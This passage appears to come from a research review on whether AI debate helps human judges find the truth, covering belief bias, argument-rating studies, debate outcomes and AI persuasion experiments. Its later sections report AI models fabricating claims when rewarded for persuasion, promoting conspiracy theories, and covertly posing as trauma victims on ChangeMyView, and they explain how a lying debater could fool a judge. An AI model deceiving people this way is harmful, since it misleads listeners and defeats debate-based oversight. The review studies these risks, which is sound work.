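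Argument quality made about the same difference whatever participants believed. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) found this again with 112 people in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments ...*. Belief made a difference of 1.2 points and quality 0.68, with no sign that either altered the other's effect. A modest interaction could go undetected in samples of this size, but the result is encouraging for debate. It suggests that a prejudiced judge starts with a mistaken belief but still responds to better evidence, which is how the toy model treats a prior. Consistent with this, Carro and colleagues found that debate improved the accuracy of human judges, about half of whom had started with a mistaken general belief.

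The effect of belief itself is well supported. Deans-Browne and colleagues note that earlier experiments with one-sentence arguments also found it. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

### Discounting, backfire and polarisation

Discounting evidence, backfire and polarisation are different effects, but people sometimes conflate them when they cite results like these to show that arguing with opponents is useless or even makes things worse. Suppose someone who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder reads a sound study finding that it does not. If they look harder for flaws than they would in a study they liked, and end up at 77% when they should be at 65%, they have discounted the evidence. If they end up at 85%, the evidence has backfired.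 Polarisation means that groups move further apart, for instance when supporters and opponents of the death penalty disagree more after hearing from each other. Someone who discounts evidence still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and two groups can polarise even if only one of them moves.

In the classic study of discounting, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one finding that it did not. Supporters thought the first study was better conducted and more convincing, while opponents preferred the second. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, and it replicates well. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, about 660 people rated two studies of violent video games. Those who believed the games were harmful gave an average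 of 4.71 to a study that found an effect and 3.21 to one that did not. Sceptics gave 3.36 and 4.15, respectively. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer examining arguments they disagree with and try harder to refute them.

Lord and colleagues also reported that both groups became more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence. This finding is much less secure, because they asked participants how far their views had shifted instead of measuring those views before and after. In the video game study, polarisation appeared when people described their own change but not when the researchers measured it. The 1979 experiment also gave everyone both studies, so it had no comparison group that saw different evidence.

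Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, fixed both problems by measuring people's views before and after randomly varying the evidence they saw about gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty. On average, neither supporters nor opponents moved away from the evidence in any of the three experiments. Corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* show that evidence in favour of raising the minimum wage increased support by 0.77 points among opponents and by 0.35 among people who already favoured a raise. The gap is partly due to supporters already being near the top of the scale. On the death penalty, each study that found no deterrent effect lowered support by 0.33 points among supporters and had no clear effect on opponents. In both cases, the people who moved furthest towards the evidence were those the usual account considers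 most likely to backfire.

Guess and Coppock point out that averages like these can't rule out backfire in some individuals. But other attempts to find it have mostly failed too. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter ran five experiments that, by Guess and Coppock's count, tested 36 versions of the original design on a range of issues and found backfire in one. Vaccines are a partial exception. Two studies, one by Nyhan and colleagues and one by Nyhan and Reifler, found that correcting a false belief about vaccines could make people who distrusted vaccines less willing to get vaccinated. Backfire is therefore possible but rare, and conversations with AI systems have even reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

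The best-known evidence for polarisation outside the laboratory is *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* by Bail and colleagues (2018). They paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians and commentators on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative than a randomly chosen comparison group. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

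Random assignment makes this better evidence of movement in the wrong direction than the 1979 study. But it is one experiment on one platform, it found a clear effect in only one party, and it did not test how people respond to a well-made argument. Participants saw a stream of posts from political opponents, many of them presumably written for those opponents' own supporters. People may resent such posts and still respond sensibly to a study of the minimum wage. An AI debate is more like that kind of study than like the posts, provided that judges don't come to see one of the debaters as a political enemy.

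### How the same evidence can rationally divide people

Even when people's views move apart, they may not be reasoning badly. Freeborn and colleagues show how shared evidence can divide people, using polls of Americans from before and after Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified to the Senate in September 2018. Before the hearing, 32% believed Ford, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. Afterwards, 45% believed Ford, including 73% of Democrats, and 33% believed Kavanaugh, including 74% of Republicans. The polls can't be used to separate the effect of the testimony from that of the news coverage, but a simple calculation shows that testimony alone could divide careful thinkers in this way.

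Suppose two people each consider a claim 50% likely, and a source then asserts it. They agree that a truthful source asserts the truth 90% of the time and that an untruthful one asserts a falsehood 90% of the time. They disagree only about whether this source is truthful, which the first person considers 80% likely and the second 20% likely.

For the first person, the chance of hearing this assertion if the claim is true is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the claim is false, the chance is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Since both possibilities started out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.26), or 74%. For the second person the two chances swap places, and the answer is 26%. In general, someone who starts at 50% and trusts the source with probability *t* ends up at

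**0.1 + 0.8*t***

At *t* = 0.5 the assertion has no effect. The two people began in complete agreement about the claim, heard the same assertion and made no errors, but finished 48 percentage points apart.

The second person moves away from the assertion only because they suspect deliberate deception. If they and the first person instead thought an untruthful source was merely careless and right half the time, both would move toward the assertion, to 82% and 58%, with the less trusting person moving less. This may partly explain why discounting is common and backfire is rare, since readers often think a source is unreliable but seldom think it says the opposite of the truth.

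Trust can also change with what the source says. Suppose a listener is 90% sure that a claim is false and has no opinion about the source, so that *t* = 0.5. If the source asserts the claim, the listener's belief doesn't change, but their trust in the source falls from 50% to 18%. If the same source then asserts something unrelated that the listener considers 50% likely, the listener's belief in that second claim drops to 24%. Disagreement about one question can therefore spread to an unrelated one, again without any mistake.

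Groups often become more extreme after discussion. *Knowledge through social networks* similarly argues that this shift may be a reasonable response to new information if members hear arguments that are new to them. But showing that divergence can be rational does not show that it usually is. Guess and Coppock observe that Bayesian models are compatible with almost any pattern of opinion change, including backfire, so a model's fit to a pattern is weak evidence of how people actually reasoned. Trust in a source also cannot explain why people preferred one of two arguments made from the same sentences, when the only real difference was the conclusion.

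For AI debate, the calculation implies that a judge's view of the speaker can matter as much as the argument. Researchers can remove one kind of favouritism possible on Debate.org by hiding names and party labels, but they cannot hide which answer each debater defends. In most experiments the judge also knows that one debater is defending a falsehood. A judge who is 80% sure that Bob's answer is correct therefore has reason to think, before anyone has spoken, that Alice is probably the liar. If Alice then truthfully reports a fact that the judge cannot check and had considered 50% likely, the judge's belief in it falls to 26% with the numbers above.

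Alice can escape this by saying something the judge can verify. If the judge checks one of her statements and finds it true, trust in her rises from 20% to 69%, and the next fact she reports moves the judge from 50% to 65%. But a skilled liar can gain trust the same way, by lying only where the judge can't check.

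## Can people tell a good argument from an effective one?

Judges who can't check a debater's facts have to rely on the quality of the arguments. People may call an argument good because it persuades or because it deserves to persuade, but debate works only if judges favour the arguments that deserve to win. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) surveyed theories of argument going back to Aristotle and sorted their criteria into logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality.

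Three raters then scored 304 short texts from debate websites on each quality, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The table includes their scores for one text, whose writer wanted to ban plastic water bottles except in emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina. The writer argued that the bottles pollute the land, that they contain only filtered tap water and that "big companies get 1000% of the profit".

| Quality | What it requires | Scores for the bottle argument | Agreement on all texts (α) | Texts on which all three raters agreed |
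|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Believable, relevant premises that give enough support to the conclusion | 3, 2, 2 | 0.44 | 40% |
| Rhetorical | Success in persuading the intended audience | 3, 1, 2 | 0.45 | 42% |
| Dialectical | Helping to settle the issue in a way the audience can accept, including by answering foreseeable objections | 3, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 41% |

An α of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The values are for whichever two raters agreed most, so they overstate the agreement among all three.

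Two of the raters gave the bottle argument the top score for believable premises, although it claims that a company receives ten times the total profit, which is impossible. Wachsmuth and colleagues had asked raters whether the premises were worthy of belief, not whether they were true, because the truth is often unclear. An argument can therefore get a perfect logical score even if its premises are false.

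The scores for logical and rhetorical quality were highly correlated (0.81). Debate would benefit if sound arguments were nearly always the persuasive ones, but this correlation is poor evidence that they are. The raters guessed how persuasive each text would be, and nobody measured whether it changed anyone's mind. The same person also gave both scores, so a rater who liked an argument may have scored it higher on both. Persuasiveness also seems hard to judge from a text. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth, 2020) tested how well programs could learn such scores from the text alone, and rhetorical quality appeared to be the hardest to learn.

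The raters scored the texts lowest on answering objections. They gave 231 of the 304 texts the bottom score on this criterion and only one the top score. People writing alone rarely address the other side's case, and an opposing debater could supply what they leave out.

### Raters can agree and still be wrong

The texts came from *Which argument is more convincing?*, an earlier study by Habernal and Gurevych (2016). They thought that scoring a single argument was too subjective, so they had people compare two arguments for the same side of an issue. About 3,900 online workers judged 16,927 pairs on 16 issues. Five workers judged each pair, and each wrote down a reason for their choice.

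The workers' choices were highly consistent. If people share a standard and prefer argument A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. After Habernal and Gurevych removed ties and unreliable answers, about 400 pairs remained for each side of an issue. They had to discard only about 35 of these to eliminate every circular preference, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

However, the workers were told not to judge whether a claim was true, and their agreement was not about soundness. In one pair of arguments for compulsory physical education, the first blamed a lack of exercise for 112,000 deaths so far in 2011, and the second was little more than an insult to the children of rich parents. Four of the five workers chose the first, and one explained that it "uses statistics, and doesn't make assumptions". But that argument gave no source for the number and assumed that a lack of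 exercise had caused the deaths.

People can also apply a shared standard to arguments for a false conclusion. Habernal and Gurevych trained a program to predict which argument in a pair the workers would choose, on issues it had not been trained on. It was correct on 84% of the pairs that supported creationism and 66% of those that supported evolution.

A simple calculation shows why agreement can't settle the matter. Suppose that several raters independently choose between a sound argument and an unsound one, and that each picks the sound one with probability *p*. Two of them will agree with probability

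***p*² + (1 − *p*)²**

If each rater independently picks the sound argument with probability *p*, two raters agree 58% of the time whether *p* is 0.7 or 0.3, so the level of agreement doesn't reveal whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. A majority of five would pick the sound argument 84% of the time if *p* is 0.7, but only 16% of the time if *p* is 0.3. Hiring more judges therefore makes the verdict less accurate if a persuasive falsehood fools most of them.

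Raters also agree less on who won a debate than on the quality of its parts. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), five professional annotators assessed 51 debates, most of them between a person and a language model. Their agreement, on a similar scale, was 0.86 for questions such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether a debater had dealt with counterarguments, but 0.41 for who had won. In 27% of cases, the winner they named was not the debater whose arguments they had scored higher. The figure was 41% for four language models, including GPT-4o, though these models are well behind current ones.

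Many of the topics were matters of opinion, such as whether cats are better than dogs, so a verdict that didn't match the points wasn't necessarily a mistake. But a judge in an AI debate has to name a winner, and scoring the individual arguments first might make judges' verdicts more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

### What wins an organised debate

Live debates measure persuasion better than raters' guesses do. In the American series Intelligence Squared, two teams of experts argue for and against a motion, and the audience votes before and after. The winner is the team whose share of the vote increases more. Scoring the change partly corrects for what the audience already believed, although a team that starts with most of the votes has fewer left to gain.

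*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) traced how ideas passed between the teams in 108 of these debates. It looked for new words that one team introduced during the discussion and the other team then used at least twice. Winners took up more of their opponents' new words than losers did, usually to attack the point. In a sample of 50 such words, the team that took up the word was challenging the point in 26 cases and supporting it in 7. Most of the rest were false matches, in which the two teams used the same word for different ideas.

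In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", one team said that young people had an advantage as "digital natives". The other team replied that members of Generation X had founded the companies that made young people digital natives. That team gained 20% of the votes and its opponents gained 5%.

Patterns like these predicted the winner 63–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 60% for a prediction based on laughter and applause. The result fits the idea that bystanders welcome attacks that would annoy the person under attack, since direct challenges were associated with failure on ChangeMyView. It doesn't show that the attacks were sound, because a word count would score a weak reply the same as a decisive one. In this reply, for example, who founded the technology companies has little bearing on whether growing up with their products is an advantage. The attacks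 also may not be why teams won, since a team whose opponents make weak points has more to attack.

Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017), in *Winning on the Merits*, tried to separate what the teams argued from how they argued it, using 118 debates from the same series. An algorithm divided each debate into about 14 topics and labelled each topic strong or weak for each team. In a debate about abolishing the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocent people might be a strong topic for the abolitionists and a weak one for their opponents. Wang and colleagues predicted the winner 73.7% of the time using these labels and measures of style, compared with 66.1% using style alone. They conclude that content plays a crucial role.

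The paper's title claims more than its method can support, because nobody assessed the merits of the topics beforehand. During training, the algorithm labeled topics "strong" or "weak" in whatever way best explained who had won, and it learned the language that went with each label. Speakers on "strong" topics used more formal and concrete words, expressed more negative emotion and said "we" more often, while speakers on "weak" topics said "you" more often and sounded more joyful. In a new debate, the algorithm inferred the strength of each topic from this language. Its measure of merit therefore comes from the outcomes of past debates and the style of the current one. The improvement is also small, from 78 correct predictions to 87, and most of it disappeared when training began from random labels.

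Wang and colleagues also ran a more convincing test. Three people read the arguments from 20 debates and judged which topics were strong for which side. Among the topics that made sense to them, they considered 44.4% strong for the eventual winners and 30.1% strong for the losers. Because they hadn't been told the results, this is evidence that audiences and careful readers respond to some of the same things. But the readers agreed only modestly with one another (α was 0.32), and they saw the arguments in the speakers' own words, so eloquence could have swayed both them and the audience.

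### Rating the debaters

Another approach is to measure the debaters' skill and see what remains after accounting for it. Luu, Tan and Smith (2019), in *Measuring Online Debaters' Persuasive Skill from Text over Time*, did the first part for 1,284 regular users of Debate.org. Voters there mostly favour the side they already agree with, so Luu and colleagues counted only voters who disagreed with a debater's position beforehand but still found that debater more convincing. They treated the debater with more of these votes as the winner.

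They started from Elo ratings, which chess players use. If two debaters have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that A wins is

**1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)**

A debater rated 100 points below an opponent is expected to win 36% of the time. After each debate, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected.

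The Elo formula is the toy model without the term for which side is correct, so only the difference in skill remains. A gap of 174 Elo points changes the log-odds by 1, so the truth advantage of 1 in the earlier examples would offset a rating 174 points lower. Because Debate.org users choose their own topics and positions, someone who always defends well-supported claims would earn a high rating without being an especially skilful persuader. Ratings may also reflect a user's place in the community, since Durmus and Cardie found in *Modeling the Factors of User Success in Online Debate* (2019) that the best predictions of success combined users' language with their social interactions.

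Luu and colleagues got better predictions by adding features of each user's writing in earlier debates, such as length and emotional words. These predictions used nothing from the current debate's text, but they were nearly as accurate as predictions based on the same features of that text. Who was arguing seems to have mattered a great deal, though such simple counts would miss most of what makes a particular argument good or bad.

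The best debaters also seem to have improved with practice. Upsets, in which the lower-rated user won, were less common late in users' careers than early on. Some of this decline comes from the method, because Luu and colleagues used each person's final rating, which depends heavily on their latest results. The forecasts are better evidence, since they were most accurate when recent debates counted most. The top 100 users also wrote longer arguments and linked to more sources over time. None of this shows whether debaters became better at finding the truth or at winning from either side, because Debate.org also has no answer key.

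### When the truth wins in groups

Experiments on group problem-solving, by contrast, use problems with known correct answers, and their results are far more favourable to debate. Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, use them to support the theory that people evolved reasoning mainly to argue with one another. In this theory, speakers want to persuade, so they look for points in their own favour and neglect the flaws. Listeners benefit from accepting what is true but need to avoid being misled. People should therefore be better at evaluating other people's arguments than at criticising their own. If so, biased debaters need not be a problem, as long as someone else judges the debate.

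Mercier and Sperber cite a 1979 experiment in which Petty and Cacioppo gave students arguments for a new university exam. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed a similar exam. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's opinion that undergraduates should take the exam because graduate students have to. Students who would have to take the exam were influenced much more by the strong arguments than by the weak ones. Mercier and Sperber conclude that people evaluate arguments accurately when they are motivated to. A bored judge in an AI debate may lack that motivation.

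Their most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. In the usual version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose A and 4, but the answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but when people worked in groups, 80% of the answers were correct.

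Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins", because once one member understands the answer, they can convince everyone else. According to Mercier and Sperber, transcripts show that most people change their minds only once they are thoroughly convinced they were wrong, rather than deferring to the cleverest member. The groups did better than "truth wins" would predict. If each of five people has a 10% chance of knowing the answer, the chance that at least one knows it is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%. For 80% of groups to get it right, groups must often work out the answer during the discussion, and Mercier and Sperber note that in many cases nobody had it at the start.

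Other researchers doubt that these skills are general. In *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments* (2011), Harrell argues that people without special training are poor at evaluating arguments, and points to evidence in studies that Mercier and Sperber themselves cite. In one, people's view of which side had the burden of proof depended on who spoke first. In another, people mistook harmless repetition for circular reasoning. Harrell adds that some studies test only whether people can assess what an argument claims, not whether they can see how the premises support the conclusion. Prior beliefs also affect how people rate arguments, which is another reason to doubt that they are good evaluators in general.

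Two of Harrell's points are encouraging for debate, though. People reasoned worse when they took part in an argument than when they watched one, and a debate judge mostly watches. Students also improved when they took courses in reasoning, and developers could train judges the same way.

Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, object to the theory itself. They argue that if people reason in order to persuade, discussion should make them better at defending what they already believe rather than more willing to give it up. They propose that reasoning is a private version of conversation whose main purpose is to reach new conclusions, but they admit that Mercier and Sperber's theory better explains why people look for evidence for their own side. Mercier and Sperber could answer that their theory also covers listeners,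 who gain by accepting good arguments. Debate doesn't depend on who is right, because the groups solved the puzzle regardless of why people evolved to reason.

### Which truths win

It matters much more whether the result holds for other questions, and Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that groups get very mixed results on other kinds of task. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) explain when the truth should win in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks*. They call an answer demonstrable if four conditions hold.

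1. The group shares a system, such as arithmetic or logic, within which the answer is correct.
2. The group has enough information to reach the answer.
3. Members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when someone presents it.
4. A member who is right has the ability, time and motivation to explain it to them.

The card puzzle meets all four conditions. Anyone who doubts that the 7 matters can imagine a vowel on the back and see that it would break the rule. In contrast, nobody can demonstrate the value of *x* from *x* + *y* = 10 alone, because there isn't enough information.

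Political questions often fail the first condition. Wang and colleagues studied one debate on whether the United States should admit 100,000 Syrian refugees. One side said that eight out of ten Syrians its organisation had resettled found work within six months. The other said that resettling a family in the United States cost about 13 times as much as resettling them closer to home. Both claims could be true, but the audience shared no system for weighing one against the other, so even a perfectly rational speaker could not have *demonstrated* the answer to them.

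Questions that need scalable oversight may have a demonstrable answer in principle and still fail the third or fourth condition, because the full explanation is too long or too technical for the judge. Debate is supposed to solve this by narrowing the dispute to a single step that the judge can check, as in the prime-counting game. So "truth wins" is good evidence about the last step of a debate, if the debaters can reach one the judge can check. If they can't, the judge is in much the same position as the audience for the refugee debate.

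Nobody in the puzzle experiments was trying to mislead the group, either. Everyone wanted the right answer, and members who were wrong had nothing to gain from keeping the others confused. In a debate, a debater who has to defend the wrong answer wins only if the judge fails to recognise the right one.

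## Does greater persuasive power in AI systems cost accuracy?

Developers can make an AI system more persuasive without making it more truthful, and some of the most effective methods make it less truthful. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with a position on one of 707 political issues. They then exchanged messages for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them of the position, and rated it again. A control group had no such conversation. Another language model checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and judged 81% of them accurate. On a sample, its ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

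The study tested eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than that plain instruction, and tailoring arguments to the individual listener added less than half a point.

They also varied the models. In one method, a reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations predicted how far each of at least 12 draft replies would change the listener's mind, and the system sent the draft with the largest predicted effect. In another, models learned to imitate conversations that had already persuaded people. The table gives the results of both methods for open models, along with two other comparisons.

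| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, same later training | +1.8 | Rose with size |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (within chance) | +4.9 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate when the researchers trained them all in the same way, so greater persuasive power doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Selecting replies for persuasion did lower accuracy slightly. The much larger drop in accuracy between two versions of GPT-4o is harder to interpret, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained them, and the newer one may have become less accurate for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Asking for facts also lowered accuracy. The newer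 GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% under the others.

The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive shifted opinions by 15.9 points. In these, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. These figures imply roughly 6.6 false claims per conversation, about seven times the average of 0.9, and 15.5 true claims, about three times the average of 4.7.

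### Do the false claims do the persuading?

If false claims are only a side effect of making more claims, developers could check a debater's facts without making it much less persuasive. But an honest debater is at a disadvantage if the false claims themselves persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims are a side effect. A large open model was no more persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when asked for facts. Across their conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after they accounted for the total number of claims. However, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of how persuasive lying can be.

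Training models to persuade can make them lie much more. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded two small models only for how far they shifted a simulated listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, the larger model's shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. The models fabricated about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. They also fabricated more in kinds of conversation they had not trained on. The experiment doesn't settle whether the fabrications caused the extra persuasion, and a simulated listener may be easier to fool than a person. But it suggests that rewarding only persuasion will produce more falsehoods, whether or not persuasion requires them.

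### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

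| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead over them comes from a comparison within a single experiment. Its lead over uncoached debaters, measured the same way, was 6.0 points. Coaching may therefore have helped a little, but the improvement in the debaters' own results could have been due to chance.

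AI was also better at persuading people to donate money. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

Having to type put the debaters at a large disadvantage. They took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Because the researchers limited speed and length together, we can't tell which limit mattered more.

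Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may be persuasive because each claim adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or because people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

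Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

### Why volume matters for debate rules

In an AI debate, both sides normally use the same model, so neither has the advantage of being a better writer. But longer arguments can still favour the liar if a false claim takes fewer words to make than to refute. Suppose a false claim takes 15 words and a refutation takes 45. With 300 words each, the liar can make 20 false claims and the honest debater can refute six, leaving 14 unanswered. With 60 words each, the liar can make four and the honest debater can refute one, leaving three unanswered.

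A word limit hardly changes the share of claims that go unanswered, which is 70% in the long debate and 75% in the short one. It helps because the judge has three doubtful claims to consider instead of 14. Its drawback is that a correct answer may need a long explanation.

Other rules deal with the problem more directly. In the 2018 game, debaters are supposed to pursue a single line of argument, so a liar would have to defend one claim instead of adding more. A judge could also distrust everything else said by a debater caught in a falsehood, so one good refutation would count against the other 19 claims. But this rule would also punish an honest debater for an accidental error.

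Length also complicates comparisons between debate and consultancy, in which a single AI system argues unopposed. In the 2023 experiment, lying consultants had twice as much space as lying debaters. If length itself persuades, the extra space helped the consultants mislead, and some of debate's advantage may have come from its shorter speeches.

### The covert experiment on ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used accounts that looked like ordinary users' to reply to 1,061 posts on ChangeMyView. For each post, AI models drafted 16 replies, another model chose among them in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked that the replies were not harmful.

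*Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's summary, compares three kinds of reply. Generic replies, based only on the post, won a delta 17% of the time. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their posting history, and won 18% of the time. Replies from a model trained to imitate past delta winners won 9% of the time. Human users' direct replies won about 3% of the time. The personalised replies did better than 98% of users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

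These figures probably exaggerate the AI's advantage. The team discarded more than half of the posts because they had been deleted, leaving 478. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rate among the rest would be too high. The human average also includes careless replies, while each AI reply was the one another model rated highest out of 16. But the AI's speed in replying doesn't seem to explain the result, which held after the team adjusted for timing.

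The summary does not report how many of the AI's factual claims were true, but some replies contained serious lies about who was writing. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, notes that the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Readers could not check these stories and probably gave them weight as personal testimony. A debate could prevent this by banning appeals to personal experience, since an AI debater has none that would help the judge.

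The posters never consented to the study, which the university's ethics committee had approved. The researchers planned to tell the forum only after the study ended. When they told the forum in spring 2025, the moderators objected publicly and complained to the university, and the researchers abandoned their plans to publish the results.

### The same skill on the side of truth

Persuasion and accuracy can also go together. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to explain their evidence. Some then discussed the theory for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to rebut their evidence, while others chatted with the model about something unrelated. The rebuttals reduced belief by about 20%, and the reduction was just as large two months later.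 The effect was smaller but still present among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

The model was accurate even though its main instruction was to persuade. But it was almost always arguing for the truth, so it had plenty of true things to say. In 1.2% of cases (about 26 people), the participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and the model did not reduce belief. We would expect this if the truth were easier to defend, but the sample is too small to rely on.

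Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger than its arguments against them. One result suggested that the truth had an advantage. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

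The researchers then told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote conspiracies fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. The drop was partly due to the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't follow the instruction to promote the theory, and often argued against it. In the other conversations, it kept 64% of its earlier effect by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context.

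False claims helped the persuader here, unlike in the 2025 experiments on political issues. Perhaps most policy questions have true facts to cite on both sides, whereas someone defending a false conspiracy theory has few. The result also shows why checking a debater's facts is not enough, since a misleading argument can pass a fact-check on every statement. An opponent can point out what the argument omits.

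In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly. Most of the questions had known answers. People working alone were right 70.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders, who were also paid for success, had smaller effects in both directions. Accuracy was 78.0% when they argued for the correct answer and 62.4% when they argued for the wrong one.

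Claude shifted people's log-odds by 0.69 towards the right answer and by 0.65 towards the wrong one. If its skill has the same effect in both directions, and being right adds to that effect by the same amount that being wrong reduces it, then skill accounts for 0.67 (the average of the two figures) and truth for about 0.02 (half their difference). The estimates are uncertain by a few percentage points, so arguing for the truth may have given a small advantage, but skill clearly mattered much more.

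If Claude argued for the correct answer half the time, as a consultant does, average accuracy would be 68.8%, slightly below what people managed alone. It would have to argue for the correct answer on more than 55% of questions for people to be more accurate with it than alone. A more persuasive adviser raises accuracy more when it is right and lowers it more when it is wrong, so its value depends more on how often it is right.

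### From the laboratory to the judge

AI systems may be less influential in ordinary life than these experiments suggest. Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, places their overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional, because their visible influence on the world seems modest. Linch calls the experimental set-ups contrived and doubts that gifts of less than a pound are good evidence about real donations. In the 2026 experiments, paid volunteers talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, and few people would choose to have such a conversation about a topic like housing policy. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

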